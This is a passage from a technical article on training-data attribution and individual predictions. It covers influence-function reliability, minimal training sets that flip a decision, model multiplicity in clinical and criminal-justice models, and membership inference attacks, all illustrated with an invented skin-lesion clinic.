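$$\lVert\theta_{\varepsilon,T}-\theta_{0,T}\rVert\;\le\;C\varepsilon\sum_{s<T}\eta_s\left(1+e^{\,2A\sum_{s<T}\eta_s}\right)$$

The left side is the distance between the weights of the altered and original runs, and η<sub>*s*</sub> is the learning rate at step *s*. The constant *C* limits how much the reweighting changes the gradients, and *A* limits how quickly the loss and its gradient change as the weights move. Because of the exponential term, the bound allows two nearly identical runs to drift apart very quickly. It doesn't prove that they will, but the distance did grow exponentially when Schioppa and colleagues trained the language model BERT and the image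 classifier ResNet.

The researchers then measured how long the estimates remained useful. Starting from a saved model, they slightly reduced the weight of one training example at a time, continued training with the same batches in the same order, and compared the estimated and actual changes in loss. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps but soon fell to around zero. For ResNet, it was never as high and declined steadily.

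These results suggest that the estimates predict the effect of brief further training better than the effect of retraining from scratch. To correct wrong predictions, Schioppa and colleagues used the estimates to find the 50 training examples that most supported each one, relabelled them, and trained the model further on them for at most 50 steps. For BERT, this worked much better than using random examples, but for ResNet it raised the success rate by only 2% on average.

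### Noise in the retraining

Even a perfect estimate of an average effect can look wrong if the retraining results it is compared with are noisy. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error into two parts. For an estimate *f̂* of a model's output *f* after training on a given dataset,

$$\mathbf{E}\left[(\hat f-f)^2\right]=\left(\hat f-\mathbf{E}[f]\right)^2+\mathrm{Var}(f)$$

A better method can reduce the first term but not the second, which comes from the random choices made in training.

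Nguyen and colleagues measured this noise for every pair of training and test images in their small datasets. They compared 50 versions of each model trained with an image to 50 trained without it. Each set of 50 came from ten training runs, with five saved versions per run. The table gives the average *p*-value for the effect of removing an image. A *p*-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the true effect were zero, and researchers usually call an effect statistically significant when it is below 0.05.

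| Training data | Different starting weights | Same starting weights, different batches |
|---|---|---|
| 150 handwritten digits | 0.331 | 0.025 |
| 500 CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.692 | 0.487 |

These figures probably understate the noise. The statistical test treats all 2,500 pairings of the two sets of 50 models as independent, which makes effects look more significant than they are. Noise also increased with model complexity. For the digits, when only the batches varied, the average *p*-value rose from 0.025 for a two-layer network to 0.786 for a vision transformer.

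Influence functions were about as unstable as retraining. A method that measures only the angle between gradients was much more stable, with an average *p*-value of 0.003 on the digits when the starting weights varied. Nguyen and colleagues regard this as overconfidence, because the effect the method is meant to estimate was not stable. In their most detailed comparison, no method's average scores correlated with the average effects of retraining. However, the pairs whose retraining effects varied most also tended to have the most variable estimates, so computing scores from several models can help identify which pairs' estimates deserve more trust.

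Noise is less of a problem for the records that matter most here. It can hide the effect of a typical mole's record, but a few dozen training runs would reveal an effect as large as the rare tumour record's in the invented example. An influence function computed from a single model could still miss it.

### Methods that measure different things

Two methods can disagree even when both are exact. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, point out that a claim about influence involves three choices: which output to measure, how to change the training example, and how the model adjusts. They tested these choices on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, using a simple classifier with a single best solution. This let them calculate the effects accurately and rule out approximation error as the cause of any disagreement.

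Changing any one of the choices could change how the training examples ranked. Rankings based on the loss differed greatly from those based on the raw score for the correct class, or on that score's lead over the highest score among the other classes. Removing examples gave a different ranking from giving them extra weight. The ranking after a single training step was almost unrelated to the ranking from an influence function, which assumes that the model reaches a new optimum.

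The researchers then kept all three choices fixed and compared approximations with exact results. Agreement fell as the training step or the change in weight grew, except when the output changed in proportion to the model's weights. Approximation error is therefore also a real problem, but disagreement between two tools is not enough to show it. A simple neural network trained on CIFAR-10 showed the same patterns.

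The choice of output also matters in practice, and the best choice can differ between methods. Li and colleagues took 45,000 photographs, 20% of them with wrong labels, and ranked them by how much they harmed predictions on correctly labelled data. With TracIn, 54% of the top tenth had wrong labels when harm was measured by the loss, and 83% when it was measured by the raw score for the correct class. With an influence function, the same switch lowered the figure from 65% to 49%, while using the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class gave 78%.

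To find out why a model diagnosed a tumour instead of a mole, an investigator should measure the difference between the scores for those two diagnoses, because the total loss on a long generated report would also reflect its wording. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, warn that influence scores based on a single output tend to favour training texts with similar wording. They instead measure influence on an internal direction that represents a trait, such as flattery.

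### Near-exact results for one fixed training run

MAGIC removes two of these sources of error by fixing the random choices in training and calculating the derivative through the whole run. Ilyas and Engstrom tested it by removing random subsets of the training data and repeating the run with the same starting weights and data order. With 1% of the data removed, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes in loss well. Its accuracy fell as the removed subsets grew towards 20% of the data.

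This is strong evidence that influence functions can work in deep networks, and it seems to conflict with the fading that Schioppa and colleagues found. The results probably differ because the two groups calculated influence and trained their models differently. Schioppa and colleagues computed scores at one saved model, whereas MAGIC follows every later step. MAGIC also requires smooth training, in which small changes to the data weights cause only small changes in the derivative. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and adapting them can take work. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then can't measure the influence of the data used in those steps.

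MAGIC has an advantage for a clinic because it estimates what the clinic's own model would have predicted without a particular record, which an average over retrained models cannot show. For one test output, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, so averaging its estimates over 50 training runs would take as much computation as 150 to 250 training runs for each patient. A developer can instead reuse models trained on random subsets for every patient.

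However, the near-exact results are for random groups, and Ilyas and Engstrom did not test removing single decisive records. Such a record would be missing from only about 1% of their subsets. Derivatives are also least reliable for these records, as the regression example with leverage 0.9 showed.

### Removing one example at a time

Li and colleagues, who developed LoRIF, tested single removals directly. Before calculating any scores, they chose 50 passages at random from a training set of 1,024. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, once on the full set and once without each chosen passage, for 2,550 runs in all. Runs with the same seed had the same starting weights and batches, apart from the missing passage. They averaged both the measured effects and the estimates over the seeds.

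Across 487 test passages, the average rank correlation between the estimated and measured order of the 50 removals was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA. If scores and effects roughly follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.4 means a method puts two random examples in the right order about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

This is useful information about ordinary examples, but it is not enough to establish what any one of them did. The conditions were also favourable, because the training set was small and averaging over 50 seeds removed much of the noise. Since the removed passages were a random sample, the test provides little evidence about rare passages with very large effects.

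The same study compared methods on a larger set of about 233,000 passages, using the linear datamodeling score with subsets of half the data.

| Method | Linear datamodeling score | Time to score 487 test passages |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.39 | 20 hours |
| LoRIF | 0.34 | 287 seconds |
| LoGRA | 0.31 | 211 seconds |
| TrackStar | 0.26 | 241 seconds |
| GradDot | 0.06 | 210 seconds |
| Similarity of internal representations | 0.01 | 0.15 seconds |

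The last row shows that similarity between a model's representations was almost useless for predicting the effect of training on different data. This supports the earlier warning against confusing resemblance with influence.

For each of ten test passages, Li and colleagues removed the 128 training passages that LoRIF ranked highest, less than 0.1% of the data. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by 0.87 on average. Removing the 128 lowest-ranked passages reduced it by 0.07. This test shows that LoRIF can find an influential group of passages, but not which passages in the group are responsible.

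### Finding the source of a fact

Sindlinger and colleagues also tested whether influence scores identify data that a model demonstrably learned from. Besides the facts described earlier, they removed sentences containing one of four grammatical patterns and retrained the model. One pattern was the use of words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative. With the largest training set, removing these sentences lowered accuracy on the pattern from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

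For test cases that only the full model got right, they then scored about 5 million training sentences and examined the ten highest-scoring. To focus on the pattern, they subtracted each sentence's influence on a wrong version of the test sentence from its influence on the correct one. With the best method, up to 86% of the top ten contained the removed pattern for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30% did for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both parts of the fact, and in Wikipedia at most 26% did.

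Some of the apparent misses may be real influences. In the models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two parts, and deletion experiments by Nadkarni and colleagues suggest that such sentences can help a model learn the fact. Other misses look like artifacts, including the roughly 22% that were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." These probably ranked highly because the method scales all gradients to the same length. Sindlinger and colleagues used one random seed, and they did not test facts with a single source because they included only facts whose parts appeared together at least ten times.

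Results for larger language models are also modest. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Ruis and colleagues (2025), who applied EK-FAC to models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Documents supporting a fact were among the 500 highest-ranked in only 30–55% of cases. They also report that TrackStar was worse at finding documents that state a fact than BM25, a keyword search that gives more weight to rare words. However, keyword search can't show whether the model learned the fact from the documents it finds.

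Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, avoided this ambiguity by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter language model on documents about made-up functions. Each function always returned the same value, which the model could have learned only from that function's documents. When each function had a single document, TRAK ranked that document first about 90% of the time and EK-FAC 70%. The other gradient-based methods stayed below 35%.

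When each function had 50 documents, the share of them ranked in the top 50 fell below 10% for TRAK and to 45% for EK-FAC. A low score for any one document may be correct here, since the model could learn the value from the other 49. But the methods also failed to identify the documents as a group. When documents were added that were worded like the test question but described an irrelevant function, TRAK's success fell to about zero, even when each fact had only one source. Keyword search did well throughout because the function names were distinctive.

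Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the way language models calculate loss. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct next word or word fragment, the gradient of the usual loss is

$$\nabla L_{\text{usual}}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

where the log-odds loss is −log[*p*/(1−*p*)]. When the model has learned a word with 99% confidence, the usual gradient is only a hundredth as large as the log-odds gradient. The words that state a well-learned fact can therefore have almost no effect on a document's score. Using the log-odds loss and counting only the highest-scoring words in each document raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

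Changing the loss also helped in a retraining test on a separate set of facts. When the researchers removed the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model, factual accuracy fell by 8% with the original scores and by 40% with the log-odds loss. For EK-FAC, the drop grew from 30% to 46% with both changes. A method can therefore miss influence because of a correctable flaw in its score, and earlier negative results may understate what these methods can do.

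### What an investigator can conclude

A high score makes a record a good candidate for testing by retraining, particularly if the record ranks near the top across several trained models and the investigator measures the exact difference between the two diagnoses. The score does not prove that the prediction depended on the record. Its size is meaningful only if retraining has shown that the method predicts the size of effects on similar data.

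Checking one candidate takes much less computation than searching all the records. In the invented example, 20 training runs with the first patient's record and 20 without it would estimate its influence of 0.82 with a standard error of about 0.09. If the difference between the two sets of runs is close to zero, the investigator should also try removing the record together with its near-duplicates.

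Finding no high score is weak evidence that no decisive record exists. The model may have memorized the record so well that its gradient has almost vanished, damping may have hidden its effect, or the record may be in a vendor's data that the investigator can't search. Suppose an investigator believes there is a 20% chance that a diagnosis depends on one record, and uses a method that finds such records half the time and never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls only to about 11%.

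A developer could measure the miss rate by adding a few invented conditions to the training data, each with a single record, and checking how often the method finds those records. Without such a test on similar data, an empty search result should not reassure the clinic.

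## How few examples must be removed to change a decision

Influence is an average over many training runs, but a patient gets one diagnosis and a loan applicant gets one answer. For them, the relevant measure is how much the training data would have to change to alter that decision. A prediction has broad support if it stays the same after a thousand records are removed. If removing one record changes it, the prediction may depend on that record, or it may have been so close to the borderline that almost any change to the data would have altered it.

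### The smallest set that flips a prediction

Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, looked for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would reverse a given prediction, partly to help people contest automated decisions. Nobody can retrain without every possible set, so they estimated the effects with influence functions. Their simpler algorithm works as follows:

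1. Estimate how much removing each training example would change the predicted probability for the test case.
2. Sort the examples so that those giving the current prediction the most support come first.
3. Add up the estimated changes, one example at a time, until the total carries the probability across the decision threshold, usually 0.5.
4. Return the examples counted so far, or report failure if the list runs out.

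A refined version approximates the model without this set, re-estimates the influences and looks for a smaller set inside the first one. It took 2.3 passes on average and often made the sets much smaller, for example reducing one from 352 essays to 134.

They tested the method on logistic regression, which is convex, meaning that its training loss has a single lowest point. Retraining therefore adds no random variation, and one new model is enough to check each set. These are the refined algorithm's results for models that used word counts as features:

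| Task | Test cases with a set found | Flip confirmed by retraining | Average size of set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 78% | 78% | 151 |
| Essay grades | 12% | 11% | 134 |
| Emotions | 91% | 91% | 345 |
| Hate speech | 67% | 60% | 415 |
| Tweets | 99% | 91% | 177 |

With features from the language model BERT, retraining confirmed a flip for 8% to 72% of test cases. In those cases, removing the identified training examples is enough to change the prediction, though a smaller set may also be enough. A prediction may still be unstable if the search finds no such set.

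Changing a confident prediction generally required removing more training examples, but there were many exceptions, so a high predicted probability does not guarantee that a prediction depends on many examples. In one case, the model had classed a favourable review of a film with a "sex drugs and show tunes plot" as negative. Removing a single hostile training review, of a "melange of sex psychology drugs and philosophy", corrected the mistake. The two reviews share a few words and little else, which Yang, Jain and Wallace suggest could be grounds for overturning the prediction.

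Removing one training example can flip a decision even if that example has little influence on the prediction. Suppose removing one record lowers a model's probability for a diagnosis from 0.51 to 0.49. For another patient, removing one record lowers it from 0.95 to 0.45. Both diagnoses flip, but only the second depends heavily on the removed record. An auditor should therefore report how much the probability changed as well as how many examples were removed.

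Searching for sets of training examples can also reveal that a prediction depends on a pair of near-duplicates, which leave-one-out retraining misses. The search may still fail to find the pair, because influence functions underestimate the effect of removing both.

### Changing labels instead of removing examples

Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, asked how few training labels would have to change to flip a prediction. Relabelling an example usually has a larger effect than removing it. In logistic regression, an example's pull on the weights is proportional to the probability the model gives to the other label. If the model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.95, removing the example takes away a pull of 0.05. Changing the label also adds a pull of 0.95 in the opposite direction, for a total change of 1, which is 20 times as large.

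Relabelling fewer than 2% of the training points was often enough to flip a prediction in these convex models, but not always, although the paper's abstract states that it "can always flip a prediction". Depending on the data and features, the algorithm found a set of points to relabel for 61% to 100% of test cases, and retraining confirmed the flip for 39% to 87%.

The size of the set can also reveal damage that accuracy does not show. When the researchers corrupted up to 30% of the labels, accuracy hardly fell, but the sets became clearly smaller. In another test, they switched 1,000 of the 9,632 labels in a hate-speech dataset. The model then classed "We will never forget their heroism" as hate speech, and the algorithm traced the error to a single mislabelled text, "TRUTH NO LIE," which a search for similar sentences would probably have missed.

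### Removing top-ranked examples from neural networks

Most of these algorithms add up separate scores for each example, which can count the same information twice when the data contain near-duplicates. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, instead score a whole set *S* by how much more uncertain the prediction for a case *x* would be without it:

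$$\text{information loss}(S;x)=\mathcal{H}[f(x)\mid D\setminus S]-\mathcal{H}[f(x)\mid D]$$

Here *D* is the training data and 𝓗 is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The method approximates the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches a variance to each prediction. A set's score is then half the natural logarithm of the factor by which removing the set multiplies the variance, so a set whose removal quadruples the variance scores about 0.69.

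The researchers tested the scores on 100 correctly classified images from each of two datasets and 50 test cases from a text task. For each test case, they removed the highest-ranked training examples that shared its label and retrained the network, repeating this with larger sets until the network's answer became wrong. On the image datasets, removing the examples chosen by the new methods caused more errors than removing those chosen by older methods, although TRAK came close on CIFAR-10. On the text task, an influence function with EK-FAC did better than the new methods when the sets were small.

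Some of these flips probably came from random variation in training, since a borderline image had a new chance to flip at each set size. Comparing the methods, one of which removed random examples, is therefore more informative than the flip rates themselves.

The Gaussian process calculates its variance from the inputs, not the labels, so the only record of a rare tumour would get the same score whether its diagnosis was right or wrong. The method can help find the record that a prediction depends on, but a doctor would still have to check the diagnosis.

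### The same test for statistical studies

Economists face a similar problem when a study's conclusion depends on a few households. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, measure the smallest share of the data whose removal would change a result's sign, its statistical significance or both. Checking every set of four observations out of 400 would take over 33 years at one second per analysis, so they use calculus to estimate each observation's effect and add up the largest effects, as Yang, Jain and Wallace do. Repeating the analysis once without those observations shows whether the conclusion really changes.

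In a study of microcredit in Mexico, removing one observation out of 16,500 changed the sign of the estimated effect on household profit. In a study of Medicaid in Oregon, removing less than 1% of the sample reversed the sign of some estimated health effects. Other results held after the removal of 5% or even 10%. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) applies the same measure to gene-expression studies.

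Broderick and colleagues found that the fragility comes from an effect that is small relative to the variation in the data, and that collecting more data doesn't remove it. For example, suppose a treatment raises income by an average of 0.02 standard deviations in a million people, and the individual effects follow a bell curve. The standard error is 0.001, so the estimate is 20 standard errors above zero. Yet removing the 1% of people with the largest gains lowers the average by about 0.027, which makes it negative.

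No single person matters in this example, because reversing the result takes more than 7,000 removals. A prediction about a rare tumour can instead be fragile because almost all of its support comes from one record. Broderick and colleagues advise researchers to keep a fragile result but be more cautious about applying it to other populations. A clinic could treat a fragile diagnosis the same way.

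### Leave-one-out unfairness

Black and Fredrikson, who wrote *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, consider a decision unfair if it depends on whether one other person happened to be in the training data. For a person *x*, they define leave-one-out unfairness as

$$\mathrm{LUF}(A,S,x)=\max_{i,k}\left|\Pr[h_S(x)=k]-\Pr[h_{S^{\setminus i}}(x)=k]\right|$$

where *h<sub>S</sub>* is a model trained on *S* and *k* is any possible answer. In the terms used so far, this is the largest influence, positive or negative, that any training example has on any answer for that person. It doesn't matter whether the answer is correct.

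Researchers tested how often removing a single training example changes a prediction, using datasets of credit applications, census incomes, brain recordings of seizures, pictures of clothing and pairs of faces. For each dataset, they trained one network on the full training set and 100 more (50 for faces), each without one randomly chosen example. All the networks for a dataset had the same random seed. The share of cases whose prediction changed in at least one retrained network ranged from about 4% to 77%, with about 7% for credit applications, 10% for census incomes and 77% for faces. Many of the affected predictions had confidence above 0.9. Linear models were much more stable on every dataset except faces, and the predictions that changed were mostly those with confidence near 0.5.

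These rates do not measure how many people's predictions depend on a particular record, because each network was trained with only one seed and removing any example can change predictions at random. Counting anyone whose prediction changed in even one of 100 networks also inflates the total. If someone's prediction flips at random in only 1% of retrained networks, the chance of at least one flip in 100 is 63%. For faces, the program also chose new pairs during training, which added randomness that the fixed seed did not control.

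Black and Fredrikson also trained 100 networks on the same data with different random seeds and counted changed predictions in the same way. Changing the seed affected more cases than removing examples did on the clothing and credit data, and fewer on the census income and seizure data. Because the two effects were similar in size, general instability could account for much of the measured unfairness.

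### Equally good models that disagree

Model multiplicity is the existence of several models that perform equally well overall but differ in other ways, such as their predictions for particular people. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviews 80 papers on the subject and distinguishes it from variance, which measures how predictions change with the training data. Multiplicity also covers the effects of a developer's other choices, including the random seed, but only among models good enough to deploy. The paper argues that arbitrary decisions are especially worrying in medicine and law. Unlike a rejected job applicant, who can apply elsewhere, a patient often has no equivalent alternative.

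Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measure disagreement with self-consistency, the probability that two models from the same training process give a person the same answer. They train each model on a bootstrap sample, which a program creates by drawing *n* records at random from the *n* available and allowing repeats. If *B*<sub>0</sub> of *B* models answer "no" and *B*<sub>1</sub> answer "yes", the estimate is

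$$\text{self-consistency}=1-\frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

Self-consistency ranges from about 0.5, when the models split evenly, to 1, when they all agree. Researchers trained 101 random forests (collections of decision trees) on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. About half of the people in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter it was close to 0.5, so the choice between two such models would decide their predictions almost at random.

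Medical risk scores can be just as unstable. In *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, Riley and Collins (2023) simulated 1,000 models, each developed from a different sample of 100 patients. For one person whose true risk was about 0.5, the models' estimates ranged from 0.14 to 0.85. With 5,000 patients per sample, they still varied by about 0.1 in either direction. Riley and Collins recommend that developers rebuild each new model on at least 200 bootstrap samples and show how much each patient's estimate varies.

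In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) used models fitted to bootstrap samples to estimate the risk of death within 30 days of a heart attack. With data on 40,830 patients, these models gave a person with an estimated risk of 0.2 estimates between 0.15 and 0.25. With 500 patients, the range was about 0 to 0.8. The small model's ranking of patients by risk still looked stable on a standard measure, at 0.77 to 0.82, because that measure averages over all patients.

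An unstable estimate matters only if it could change a decision. In *Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period*, a child with an estimated risk of 0.2 had a bootstrap range of 0.10 to 0.30. The whole range was above the 0.08 threshold for high risk, so the child's classification stayed the same.

These models become stable with more patients because they use only a handful of predictors, such as age and blood pressure, and every patient helps to estimate the effect of each predictor. But a network that learns thousands of kinds of lesion may have only one example of a rare tumour, however large the dataset is.

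### Telling dependence on one record from general instability

A developer who counts only how often models disagree can't easily distinguish the two problems. The table shows invented results for three patients in the skin-lesion example, with self-consistency in brackets.

| Patient | Correct in runs with new seeds, same data | Correct in runs on bootstrap samples | Largest influence of any one record |
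|---|---|---|---|
| Typical mole | 99% (0.98) | 99% (0.98) | 0.00 |
| Borderline lesion | 50% (0.50) | 50% (0.50) | 0.00 |
| Rare tumour | 92% (0.85) | 62% (0.53) | 0.82 |

When only the seed changes, the rare tumour's diagnosis looks fairly stable because every model has trained on the decisive record. A bootstrap sample omits any given record about 37% of the time, so training on bootstrap samples lowers the share of correct diagnoses to about 62% (0.63 × 0.92 + 0.37 × 0.10), and self-consistency falls almost to that of the borderline lesion. A large drop from seed-only runs to bootstrap runs suggests that the prediction depends on particular data, though not necessarily on one record.

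To check whether a single record drives a prediction, the developer can sort the bootstrap models by whether their sample included that record, as Feldman and Zhang did with random subsets. For the rare tumour, one group is right 92% of the time and the other 10%. For the borderline lesion, no record splits the models this way. If no single record explains a large drop, the developer should try sets of near-duplicates.

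Searching through many records will turn up some large differences by chance. If 50,000 records had no influence on a borderline case, and each were tested by comparing 100 models trained with it to 100 trained without it, the largest apparent influence would still be about 0.3. A record with an apparent influence near 0.3 therefore needs new training runs, including some that remove a randomly chosen record for comparison.

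All this takes a lot of computation. Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues (2024), in *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals*, point out that training many copies of a large model is often impractical, and that copies trained on one dataset all share its flaws. Copies trained on the same wrong diagnosis may all agree on the same wrong prediction.

### Does a prediction that rests on one record deserve trust?

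Suppose the developer has confirmed that a new patient's diagnosis depends on one earlier record. The new patient has the same rare tumour as the earlier one with probability 0.6, and the recorded diagnosis is right with probability 0.95. If the tumours are different, the model is effectively guessing and is right with probability 0.1. The probability that the new diagnosis is correct is

$$0.6\times0.95+0.4\times0.1=0.61$$

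The case for using the prediction is that 0.61 is much better than 0.1, the rate for guessing. Feldman's theorem implies that a model ignoring its only record of the tumour would be less accurate on average. A remote clinic without a specialist, for instance, may also have nothing better available.

The main argument against relying on one example is that no second example confirms the recorded diagnosis or shows how much the tumour's appearance varies. The model may still report a confidence of 0.95. If the record is wrong, every later patient with the tumour may get the same wrong diagnosis. In this case, however, the match between the patients is the bigger weakness. Being certain of the recorded diagnosis would raise the total probability only to 0.64, while a match probability of 0.9 would raise it to about 0.87.

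A developer can't check a prediction of 0.61 against one patient's outcome, but can test many predictions that each depend on a different single record and count how many are right. The test cases must not be chosen because the model got them right. Feldman and Zhang's networks got 72% of the affected CIFAR-100 test images right, but their search included only images that a training example had helped the networks classify correctly, so the figure probably overstates how reliable such predictions are in general.

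### Abstaining or referring the patient

Whether 0.61 is good enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a right diagnosis is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −*c* and giving no diagnosis is worth 0, acting on the model's diagnosis is better than abstaining only when 0.61 is greater than 0.39*c*. A clinic should therefore abstain if a wrong diagnosis does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a right one does good. The diagnosis might then justify another blood test but not surgery.

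Cooper and colleagues tested a system that abstains when self-consistency falls below a chosen level. On census income data, with the level set at 0.75, its error rate was 8% on the cases it answered. Individual random forests had an error rate of 17% on all cases, and the error rate on the cases where the system abstained would have been close to 40%. But such a system may abstain often. On the COMPAS data, almost half of the cases fell below 0.75. In the invented example, the same rule would catch the rare tumour if the developer used bootstrap samples, but not if the models differed only in their seeds.

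Abstentions can also be more common for some groups, as they were for men in the census data. Cooper and colleagues argue that this may be better than giving one group less accurate and more arbitrary predictions. In medicine, a similar rule would withhold diagnoses mostly from patients with rare conditions, so it would help them only if someone else could make the diagnosis.

Referral is usually better than simply abstaining. If a right diagnosis is worth 1 and a wrong one −1, the diagnosis of a specialist who is right 80% of the time has an expected value of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for the model's. The clinic should refer the patient unless the harm from the delay would exceed the difference of 0.38.

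The specialist can do better still by examining the earlier record, because 0.61 is an average over two cases. The model's diagnosis is 95% likely to be right if the two patients have the same tumour, but only 10% likely if they don't. A specialist who could always tell whether the tumours matched would accept the diagnosis for 60% of such patients and investigate the other 40% further. Re-examining the first patient's stored tissue could also confirm or correct the recorded diagnosis before anyone relied on it again.

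## Membership inference as a test of individual memorization

The clinic's specialist can re-examine the first patient's record because the clinic knows it was in the training data. An outsider may be able to work out whether a record was used for training from the model's behaviour alone, which is called membership inference. This can harm patients directly, because if a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, an outsider who learns that someone's record was used also learns that the person has that disease.

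Hu, Salcic and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning*, trace the idea to earlier work in genomics, which showed that published statistics about a dataset can reveal whether a particular person's genome is in it. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, applied it to machine-learning models that an attacker can only query. The attacker trains "shadow models" that imitate the target. Because the attacker chose the shadow models' training data, the attacker can use them to learn how a model's outputs differ between records it was trained on and records it was not. For models trained on 10,000 shopping records, the attack's median accuracy was 94% against those built by Google's online service and 74% against those built by Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing. For a dataset of Texas hospital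 discharges, it was over 70%.

### Two distributions and a ratio

Shokri and colleagues looked for differences between training records and other records in general. The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, instead asks what is normal for one particular record. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, describe it as follows:

1. Train many shadow models on random samples of similar data, half of them with the record and half without it.
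2. Note the probability *p* that each model gives to the record's correct label, and convert it to a score, φ = log[*p*/(1−*p*)].
3. Fit one bell curve to the scores of the models trained with the record and another to the scores of those trained without it.
4. Query the target model, and divide the height of the "with" curve at its score by the height of the "without" curve.

The conversion in step 2 is needed because raw probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, while the converted scores roughly follow a bell curve. The result is the likelihood ratio

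$$\Lambda=\frac{\mathcal N(\varphi;\,\mu_{\text{with}},\sigma^2_{\text{with}})}{\mathcal N(\varphi;\,\mu_{\text{without}},\sigma^2_{\text{without}})}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each set of scores. A classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, implies that no other test based on the same score finds more members at a given rate of false alarms, provided the two curves are accurate.

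Suppose that for the first patient's photograph the scores centre on 4 with the record and on 1 without it, and that both standard deviations are 1. These centres correspond to confidences of 98% and 73%. The clinic's model gives a score of 3.5, or 97% confidence. This is half a standard deviation from one centre and two and a half from the other, so

$$\Lambda=\frac{e^{-0.5^2/2}}{e^{-2.5^2/2}}=e^{3}\approx 20$$

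The observed score is about 20 times as likely if the record was in the training data as if it was not. The probability of membership also depends on the prior, which is the probability before anyone queried the model. Multiplying the prior odds by 20 turns an even prior into a probability of 95%, a prior of 10% into 69%, and a prior of 1% into only 17%. An attacker who picks a name at random from a large city would start with a prior far below 1%, while one who knows that the patient had this tumour removed at this hospital would start much higher.

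### How this relates to memorization

Carlini and colleagues estimated the two distributions by repeating Feldman and Zhang's experiment with random halves of the data. A memorization estimate compares the averages of the two groups of models, while an attacker tries to tell which group a single model belongs to.

A record's membership leakage is at least as large as its memorization. *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?* (Azize and Basu, 2024) defines this leakage as the detection rate of the best possible attack minus its false-alarm rate. One crude attack declares a record a member whenever the model predicts its recorded label. Its detection rate is the probability that the model predicts that label after training with the record, and its false-alarm rate is the same probability after training without it. The difference between these rates is Feldman's definition of memorization,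 and the best possible attack must achieve at least this difference.

The difference that membership inference detects can be much larger than memorization. In the worked example, suppose there are only two possible diagnoses, so the model is right whenever the score is above zero. Nearly all models trained with the record are right, but so are 84% of those trained without it, so memorization is only 0.16. A cut-off at 2.5, halfway between the centres, separates the groups far better: about 93% of the models trained with the record score above it, compared with 7% of the others, a difference of 0.87. The record is easy to detect because it makes the model more confident, even though it rarely changes the answer.

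Azize and Basu also calculated why some records are more exposed than others, for the simple case in which an organization publishes only the average of *n* people's data. If the attributes are independent, the leakage for a person with values *z<sub>j</sub>* depends on

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j\left(\frac{z_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right)^2$$

where μ<sub>*j*</sub> and σ<sub>*j*</sub> are the mean and standard deviation of attribute *j* in the population. The square root of this score is the distance between the "with" and "without" distributions, in standard deviations. For 1,000 people and 1,000 attributes, a typical person has a score of about 1. Someone twice as far from the mean on every attribute has a score of 4, so their two distributions are two standard deviations apart instead of one.

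Neural networks show a similar pattern. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 unusual examples at a time to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Photographs of the same kinds of object from another collection were somewhat easier to detect than ordinary training images. Images from unrelated classes with random labels were easier still. CIFAR-10 images with random labels were the easiest, so, as with the mislabelled mole, an example can be easy to detect even when the image itself is ordinary.

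### Why average accuracy hides the people at risk

An attack's average accuracy doesn't show whether it can reliably identify anyone. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks that both have an average accuracy of 50.05%. One identifies a known 0.1% of people perfectly and guesses about everyone else. The other has a 50.05% chance of being right about any given person. Only the first is a threat to anyone, because it is always right about that 0.1%.

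The simplest attack classifies a record as a member of the training set if the model's loss on it is low. Against a CIFAR-10 model, this attack was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, which the attack ranks as the most likely members, only 48% were members. Many of these were easy images that any model would fit. The attack was reliable only for the 1% with the highest losses, all of which were non-members.

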